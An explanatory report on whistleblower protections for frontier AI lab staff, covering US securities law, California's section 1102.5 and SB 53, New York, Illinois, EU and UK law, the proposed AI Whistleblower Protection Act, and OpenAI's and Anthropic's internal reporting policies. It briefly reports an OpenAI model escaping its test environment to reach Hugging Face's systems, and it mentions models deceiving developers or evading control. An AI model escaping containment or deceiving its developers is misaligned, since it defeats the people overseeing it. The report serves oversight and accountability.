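These are company promises, and Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the old terms. California's SB 53 now limits what contracts can forbid, but only for some employees and some disclosures. Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before they resign, employees there should ask for the separation agreement and any release mentioned in the equity plan, so that they have time to get advice.

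## Which disclosures the law protects

An employee can still lose their job for making a report that their contract permits, and the United States has no general law against such retaliation by private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, explains that Congress has protected workers one industry or subject at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives a 1978 law for nuclear energy as an example. A railway worker is protected when reporting a hazardous condition in good faith, even without naming a rule that anyone broke, but no federal statute gives the same protection to someone who tests AI models.

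Five questions show whether a statute covers a particular report:

1. Whom does it cover? Some statutes cover every employee, others only certain roles, and a few include contractors and former staff.
2. What can the person report? Most statutes require a suspected breach of law, but some also cover dangers that break no law.
3. Whom can they tell? A statute may protect a report to a regulator but not the same report to a manager or a journalist.
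4. What must they believe? The belief usually has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct.
5. What can they recover if the employer retaliates, and who has to prove what?

The law protects an employee only if the answers to the first four questions all favour them, so someone who told the wrong person cannot get the remedies, however generous they are.

The burden of proof often decides the case. Suppose the lab dismisses the evaluation engineer three weeks after the complaint and cites a poor performance review. In many ordinary employment claims, the engineer would have to prove that the lab would have kept them on if they had said nothing. Many whistleblower statutes use an easier test. The engineer first shows that the complaint was probably one of the reasons for the dismissal, or a "contributing factor". The lab must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter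 standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

### Securities law and stock-market listings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, protects employees of companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file reports with it. It covers reports of suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or suspected breaches of SEC rules, made to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement, lost pay with interest and legal costs, but has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The two-step test applies, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the employee doesn't also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

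The Department of Labor at first read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act narrowly. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite a complaint by two senators that the Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. It therefore probably protects American staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad.

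For a lab that goes public, such as Anthropic, the protection starts when its share registration takes effect, not when it files the paperwork. The listing also makes securities fraud easier to allege, because a listed company makes regular statements to investors about its risks. If Anthropic told shareholders that it fully tested every model and an engineer knew that it had skipped a test, the engineer could report this internally under Sarbanes-Oxley. But not every safety concern qualifies, because the disclosure still has to involve fraud or a breach of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains.

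The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has stronger remedies, including double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court, and it covers private companies as well. But it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Under the SEC's current rules, the report must be in writing and come before the retaliation. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

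An employee who raises a securities concern with a manager first, as most companies ask, has no protection under Dodd-Frank if the manager fires them before they report it to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley protects that employee at a listed lab, but an employee of a private lab has to rely on state law.

### California's general law

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for frontier lab employees, because most of the labs are headquartered in California. It protects every employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. They can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

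The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the person's job. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, explain why this matters for evaluators and red-teamers, whose job is to look for ways to make a model misbehave. Without such a rule, an employer can argue that someone who reported a dangerous result was only doing their job, not blowing the whistle. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the section also protects a report of something the recipient already knew, so an engineer doesn't lose protection just because management had already seen the test results.

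California uses the two-step test and has made the first step easier. Under the state law SB 497, courts presume retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut that presumption. The civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation is tiny for a frontier lab, but the employee can also sue for lost pay and other losses.

Section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. LawAI gives the example of a lab whose tests show that a model can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon if the person makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. If the lab releases the model anyway without breaking any law, the section doesn't protect an employee who warns the government. An employee fired for the warning might still sue under judge-made law, which forbids dismissals that violate clearly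 established public policy, but LawAI thinks even a lawyer would find it hard to predict the result.

Protecting reports that a company broke its own policies might narrow this gap, but it could also give companies a reason to put less in those policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, advised California against making a policy violation a condition of protection for reports of danger, because a company with a strict safety policy would then face more whistleblowing than a company with a vague one. They recommended basing protection on how serious and specific the danger is.

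### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 has protected some reports of danger since January 2026, but it covers far fewer employees than section 1102.5. A covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The evaluation engineer almost certainly qualifies, but a product manager who sees the same test result probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify, although an earlier version of the bill described by LawAI included them. That version set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final text lowered the number to 50.

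*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists two things that covered employees can report. The first is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a large developer ignoring its published framework. The second is a danger to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk and is both specific and substantial.

A danger must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI gives the example of a model that offers extremely effective advice on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks, which could kill hundreds of people but doesn't fit the weapons category.

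Even within those categories, weak testing is hard to report as a danger, because not knowing what longer tests would have found doesn't by itself give someone reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger. The engineer's case would be much stronger if the tests that took place had shown the model breaking into a realistic copy of a hospital network without help.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside experts, and the California Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. Section 1102.5 would protect a report to the office about a breach of law, but not one about a danger that breaks no law.

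Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only act in good faith to use it. The developer must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Updating an anonymous person requires two-way communication, which the statute does not describe, so the usefulness of the updates depends on how each lab sets up that communication.

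An employee who sues under SB 53 benefits from the two-step test, can recover legal fees, and can ask the court for temporary relief while the case continues. A court order restoring someone's access to work could help more than money several years later. But the employee provisions don't double back pay or mention equity. Kodama and Chen quote the violations for which the state can seek up to $1 million. These would cover a lab that skipped a test it had promised, but not one that retaliated by dismissing the engineer who reported the omission.

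SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures, and requires developers to notify those employees of their rights. Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5, so they can still report a breach of SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, does not appear to protect employees from retaliation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the California and Illinois laws but describes such protection only in those two.

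New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers employees, former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. Once RAISE takes effect, employees can also report a lab's breach of it under the general law, because the breach would violate state law.

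Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, does include employee protections. Like SB 53, it requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights and give them an anonymous internal process, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois also has a general law that, like New York's, protects more than reports of legal violations. Bullock and Arnold quote its standard, a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An opinion piece by Sayidali and colleagues omits Illinois, describing New York as the only exception among states that mostly protect reports of legal violations.

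An engineer in New York or Chicago may therefore have better legal protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous launch than one doing the same job in San Francisco, even though California passed the first of these frontier AI laws.

### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who help them report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and their motive doesn't matter. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can also go public in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

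The Directive puts more of the burden of proof on the employer than American law does. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, courts presume that the two are connected, and the employer has to justify what it did. Member states implement the Directive through their own laws, so compensation varies by country.

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, runs an online tool that lets whistleblowers report anonymously and exchange further messages with the Office. The engineer in California could use it, but doing so would not give the engineer European employment rights. According to Kodama and Chen, only people whose contracts come under EU law have enforceable protection.

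For those people, European law may protect reports of weak testing even if it doesn't cover every danger. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an engineer who thinks the tests were inadequate can argue that the company breached this duty. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. The engineer had nine days. The recommendation isn't binding, but missing it by so much would help show that the engineer's belief was reasonable.

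The Code's signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also commit not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. Unlike the Directive, this commitment doesn't require a breach. It probably doesn't give a dismissed employee a right to sue, but the AI Office could consider the commitment when judging whether the company complies with the AI Act.

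Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters come under British law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects reports in the public interest that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody broke a law. An appeal tribunal has interpreted "likely" to mean "probable". A report that a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore not be protected, however bad the catastrophe would be.

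### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create the first federal protection designed for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The office of co-sponsor Sen. Chris Coons (2025) said restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements were discouraging disclosures to the federal government.

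The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, regardless of role, if they reasonably believe what they report. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The people they could report to include managers, regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress.

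Employees who win would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The bill uses the two-step burden of proof. It would stop companies from using a contract to take away these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the Department had not decided within 180 days.

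The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, but its complaint procedure comes from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to file a complaint with the Department. An employee who missed the 90-day deadline might never be able to sue. The sponsors could avoid this by adding a longer complaint deadline to the bill.

Sayidali and colleagues use the case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems to show what the bill would change. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The bill would have given that employee a good claim if they reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly.

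### AIWI's amendments

AIWI supports the bill but wants changes, which Gitau and colleagues set out in their joint analysis with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They most want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. These words have no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and they would require the employee to show both a danger and an inadequate response. The company could then cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the employee was not protected.

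The objection is reasonable but somewhat overstated. The bill protects a reasonable belief, so the employee wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The wording also makes sense because most frontier models pose some danger, and the useful report is usually that a company isn't controlling it. But an engineer often can't see how other teams have responded, so even a reasonable belief may be hard to support. The older standard, which concerns only the danger, would be safer for the employee.

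AIWI also wants the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The bill now covers only federal violations, so it would protect an engineer who told a federal agency that a lab had breached SB 53 only if the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger. The gap is odd because the states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI safety.

Another amendment would protect independent evaluators. Labs give outside organisations access to models before launch, sometimes through unpaid partnerships. An evaluator who finds that a lab reported only the favourable results is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor. AIWI would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

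The bill doesn't specify whether double back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity, doubling a year's salary of about $278,500 would only replace the $557,000 the engineer lost that year. Doubling both salary and equity would give about $1.1 million. AIWI thinks courts would probably include unvested equity in some form, but it wants Congress to settle the question because employees can't plan around a probable ruling.

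AIWI also proposes fining organisations up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation and making deliberate retaliation a crime for the individuals responsible. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million. A fine that large would deter retaliation, but it seems excessive for a single demotion, and the threat of prison could make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever complained.

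The case for protecting visa holders is stronger. Many lab employees can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them, and a court victory two years later is little help to someone who has already had to leave. AIWI would give them permission to work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. It would also prohibit broad confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC's rule already does for reports of securities violations.

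The last major proposal would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Federal employees already have similar protection, although Gitau and colleagues call the proposal unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. Extending such protection to employees of private AI companies would be new, and their public disclosures could also reveal trade secrets.

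### The rival bills and where they stand

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, it would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, with double back pay and other remedies similar to those in Grassley's bill. The summary does not mention reports of dangers that break no law.

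For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as making the leading state standards national, including those for whistleblowers, which is only partly accurate. A federal duty to follow a published safety framework would give employees across the country something to report, and contractors would gain protection they lack under SB 53. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the California and Illinois laws require notice of rights and an anonymous internal process, while the draft requires neither. If courts ruled that the draft overrode SB 53's employee provisions, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to all industries.

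Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). None of the nine sections listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) protects whistleblowers. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the summary does not mention state protections against retaliation. An employee in California who reported a breach of the new federal duties could still rely on section 1102.5.

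None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026:

- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in a Senate committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill-tracking page. Grassley and Coons had proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress often finishes in December.
- The Great American AI Act has remained a discussion draft. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has published a separate broad bill with its own section on AI whistleblowers.
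- The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no later action in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee that summer had reached the House floor.

Sayidali and colleagues say the whistleblower text is most likely to get a vote as part of the defence bill, because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass.

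### Objections to broader protection

Critics can fairly ask what a "substantial and specific danger" is, because a company that can't tell which reports the law protects may treat every complaint as a potential lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, adds that whistleblower laws generally protect people who believed in good faith that something was wrong, even if they were mistaken.

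The existing cases offer limited help with frontier AI. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a police chief who had warned about understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Experts disagree about the likelihood and timing of many AI risks. The standard would work reasonably well for a report that a model had just helped testers plan an attack, but the outcome would be much harder to predict for a report that a company was training models too quickly.

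LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models could endanger trade secrets, because a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees. The usual response is to protect only disclosures to people who can keep the information secure. Grassley's bill, for example, protects employees who lawfully report to managers, agencies or Congress, but not those who go to the press. Bullock and Arnold would add a secure government office or hotline, so that companies know where sensitive information will go and employees know that someone competent will review it.

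The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and the bill wouldn't change that. An employee who gave an agency confidential test results about such a danger might be protected from dismissal but not clearly immune from a trade-secret lawsuit. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower laws explicitly grant immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which Congress could add in one sentence.

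Employers may also worry about opportunistic claims. An engineer who expects a bad review could file a safety report first and then describe any criticism as retaliation. AIWI's proposed 90-day presumption would make this easier, because the timing alone would shift the burden to the company. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes invented concerns, and a company that recorded the performance problems before the report can use those records to show it would have acted anyway. Ganz and Koch would protect people regardless of motive. This is sensible, because an employee with selfish motives can still be right that a model is dangerous.

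These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, and a manager who gave only informal criticism before the report may have little evidence to show a court. Stronger protection will therefore sometimes help a poor performer keep a job. It is probably still worth having where the reports concern large public dangers, but this drawback is a reason to define those dangers carefully.

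### The engineer's case under each law

The table assumes that the engineer reasonably believes the report is true, makes it to a recipient the law recognises, and works where that law applies. In version A, the lab broke its SB 53 framework. In version B, it broke only a voluntary policy. In version C, it kept every promise, but the engineer thinks the tests were too weak.

| Law or proposal | Version A | Version B | Version C |
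| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at a listed lab | Only if the lab may have misled investors | Only if the lab may have misled investors | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only for a securities violation reported to the SEC | Only for a securities violation reported to the SEC | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Only if a related act broke the law, such as a false public statement | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only for a false statement about catastrophic risk or a specific catastrophic danger | Only for a specific catastrophic danger |
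| New York and Illinois general laws | Yes | Only for a substantial and specific danger | Only for a substantial and specific danger |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably, because skipping the test may breach the AI Act | Probably, for the same reason | Possibly, if the tests were too weak to meet the AI Act's duties |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Only if harm is likely | Only if harm is likely |
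| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Only for a substantial and specific danger, because SB 53 is state law | Only for a substantial and specific danger | Only for a substantial and specific danger |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, if the skipped test also breached the new federal duty | No, unless a related act broke federal AI law | No |

Version C shows the gap most clearly, because no law or proposal in the table protects the engineer simply for judging the risk unacceptable. Even the broadest require either a danger the engineer can describe or a duty that the tests failed to meet. Some such limit is hard to avoid, because a court can assess evidence of a danger much more easily than it can decide how much risk a company should accept.

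The content of the engineer's report could therefore decide the case. Writing that the model broke into two of the five test networks, and that the lab has no safeguard against someone using it on a hospital, describes a specific danger, while writing "Nine days was not enough" expresses a disagreement about testing. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer before using even an internal channel, and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer a free consultation.

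## How to raise a concern inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs

No current law protects employees who complain only that a lawful launch is too risky, but a company can choose to hear such complaints and promise not to punish the people who make them. OpenAI has made that promise in a published policy. Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). As of June 2026, no other frontier lab had published a full policy on internal reports.

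OpenAI's current policy is dated 12 January 2026 and replaced a three-page version from October 2024. Anthropic first published its policy in December 2025, released an updated version to staff in February 2026 and posted that version publicly on 24 March. Neither company appears to have published a newer version by early December 2026. But Anthropic has revised the Responsible Scaling Policy itself four times since March, most recently with version 3.4 on 8 July, so anyone reporting a breach should cite the version that applied on the day it happened.

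### Misconduct reports at OpenAI

An OpenAI employee can report suspected misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service for anonymous reports that OpenAI (2026) introduced in April 2024. Under OpenAI's policy, the report then goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
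2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. If the report is too vague, the process may stop here.
3. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another team decides whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
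6. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, OpenAI updates the employee within 30 days of the report. It also tells them when it has resolved the issue.
7. After some complaints, such as those about harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI doesn't explain who the appropriate manager is when the complaint concerns a senior executive. It may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

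Some ways an employee might gather evidence count as misconduct. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include leaking to the media, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents outside its IT system unless the law protects this. An engineer who emails test results to a personal account could therefore face an investigation. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, noting where the documents are is safer than copying them.

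### Version C at OpenAI

Suppose the evaluation engineer works at OpenAI and faces version C, in which the lab ran every test it had promised but the engineer thinks the tests were too weak. The complaint counts as a safety concern, because OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming and launch processes. OpenAI prefers that the engineer discuss it with colleagues first, but the engineer can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

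Compliance then consults subject-matter experts. They look at whether the right people made the launch decision with enough information, not whether the model is safe. Compliance can end the review if it concludes that the right people were involved, or it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This test should affect what the engineer writes. If the engineer reports only that nine days was too short, Compliance may find that managers knew about the nine days and accepted the risk. The engineer would have a stronger case by reporting that the model's hacking scores were still rising when the time ran out and that the summary for senior leadership left this out, because the decision-makers lacked that information.

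The review may also come too late. The policy doesn't delay a launch while Compliance reviews a concern, and the deadlines above apply only to misconduct reports. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but doesn't say how long the review will take. SB 53 requires monthly updates for some reports, but these wouldn't help much with a launch nine days away.

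Senior leadership can override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so a concern that reaches the group may still not change the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends removing that power. OpenAI warns employees that a review may not fully satisfy them, since people can disagree about safety in good faith. That is reasonable, but the review is not an appeal against the launch.

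OpenAI promises broader protection than the law does. Its policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, so the engineer wouldn't have to show a specific danger. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly. Most American tech employees work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. If OpenAI broke its promise after a version C report, the engineer might have no claim in court.

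### How Anthropic handles suspected breaches of its RSP

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for employees' safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its published whistleblowing policy covers only RSP breaches. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published.

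Version A, where the lab breaks a statutory duty, would therefore fall at least partly under rules that outsiders can't read. Version C would belong in the general forum, because the engineer isn't alleging that anyone broke the RSP.

Since February 2026, Anthropic employees have been able to inquire informally about a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy before deciding whether to report it. A formal report alleges a breach and asks the company to investigate. By default it goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan. If the report is about that officer's conduct, the employee can send it to Anthropic's president instead. The February update also expanded the reporting channels, so the current text may list other options.

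Anthropic employees can report concerns anonymously through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic full marks for letting investigators and anonymous employees exchange messages. Anthropic's policy also provides for quarterly reports to the board. It seems to allow research partners and outside evaluators to report concerns too, though AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify this.

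### Version B at Anthropic

Suppose the engineer works at Anthropic instead and faces version B, in which the RSP promised a full test of the model's hacking ability and the company skipped part of it. Asking informally is a sensible first step, because the engineer may not know whether someone approved an exception. The promise might also be less firm than it looked, because since February 2026 Anthropic has published safety goals in a separate roadmap, and missing one of those goals may not breach the RSP.

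If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the engineer can file a formal report that quotes the relevant passage and identifies the skipped test. This report is easier to investigate than version C because someone can compare the RSP with the testing records. Anthropic says it considers internal reports of RSP breaches legally protected. AIWI was unsure which law this relied on, so the engineer shouldn't count on that protection without legal advice.

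By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the decision the engineer is complaining about. The engineer could then argue that the report concerns the officer's conduct and send it to the president, but the president is also a senior executive with a stake in the launch. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic zero out of ten on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

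Timing is as uncertain as in version C at OpenAI. Anthropic also scores zero on whether it promises an acknowledgement within seven days and on whether it promises feedback within three months. The quarterly reports should eventually bring the case to the directors, but a complaint filed just after one report could wait almost three months for the next.

### The two policies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
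| --- | --- | --- |
| What an employee can report | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected RSP breaches |
| Main recipient | Compliance for escalated safety concerns; several options for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the complaint is about the recipient | A conflict check for misconduct reports, but no separate route | The president |
| Anonymous messages in both directions | Yes | Yes |
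| Deadlines | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | None that the Future of Life Institute credits |
| The board's role | Compliance may escalate to a board committee | Quarterly reports |
| Appeal against the outcome | None | None |
| Version B | Misconduct if someone skipped the test intentionally, otherwise a safety concern | Covered |
| Version C | Covered, but only by a review of how the decision was made | Not covered; the general forum is available |

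OpenAI's policy is more useful to an employee who disagrees with a lawful decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the board hears about complaints more regularly, but only if the employee can point to a rule that the company broke.

### What is known about other labs

Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct tells employees and contractors where to take concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave the Future of Life Institute more detail in a survey. Based on those answers, Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, gets full marks for protecting people who responsibly go to the media after internal and official channels have failed. Outsiders can't check the underlying policy, so a DeepMind employee should read it before relying on it.

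Meta gives covered individuals access to a whistleblower policy that it doesn't publish. It told the Institute that it was also developing a process for reports of catastrophic risk and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Reports would therefore reach people who understand the technology, but some of them may have made the decisions in question.

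xAI has no public policy either. It has said that employees can raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which seems too narrow to cover version B or C. xAI didn't answer the Institute's 2026 survey, so its rating relies partly on answers it gave in 2025.

The *AI Safety Index* doesn't rate Microsoft, but lists it among the companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Those statistics cover all of Microsoft, so they probably reveal little about how the company handles disputes over AI safety.

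### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and made 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment of the 2026 version, it found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI's review may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy.

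One of the main improvements was giving Compliance the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier policy for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person complaining. AIWI still can't tell how independent Compliance is from Legal and senior executives. It also found no right of appeal and no published measures of how well the system works. Outside the EU, OpenAI doesn't promise to get employees' consent before sharing information that could identify them.

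The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. It based most of the criteria on international standards for whistleblowing systems and added some on AI safety. These are its July 2026 scores for five of the companies, with the criteria in five groups:

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
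| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three companies means very little. The Institute gives OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy provides for it. It also gives OpenAI zero for protecting reports about AI risk to safety bodies and regulators. But OpenAI protects reports to any government body authorised to receive them, and mentions reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues to California's Attorney General.

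The overall score seems to be the average of the five group scores. If OpenAI had full marks on both criteria, its overall score would rise to about 6.1, the highest of the five. However, the Institute gives OpenAI full marks for deadlines that apply only to misconduct reports. Changing those marks to zero as well, to reflect how OpenAI handles a safety concern, would lower the overall score to about 5.3.

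The two assessments also conflict on complaints about executives. AIWI finds no separate process in OpenAI's policy for misconduct by senior leaders, while the Institute gives OpenAI full marks for having a channel for such complaints. The difference may come from the survey, where OpenAI said employees can report to a board member or committee. The policy doesn't list that option, so an employee who had read only the policy wouldn't know about it.

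Scores of zero also need careful interpretation, because the Institute gives zero when it has no information, and a company may run a good system without disclosing it. Still, the low scores for oversight are hard to dismiss. None of the companies gets any credit for tracking results such as retaliation rates and employee satisfaction, or for having an outside auditor certify its system.

### Why publishing a policy does not prove that it works

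AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. It asks labs to publish first their full policy (Level 1 transparency) and then evidence of how the system performs (Level 2). That evidence could include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, their outcomes, and how many people left the company after reporting. OpenAI has published a policy and Anthropic has published a partial one, but neither regularly publishes this kind of evidence.

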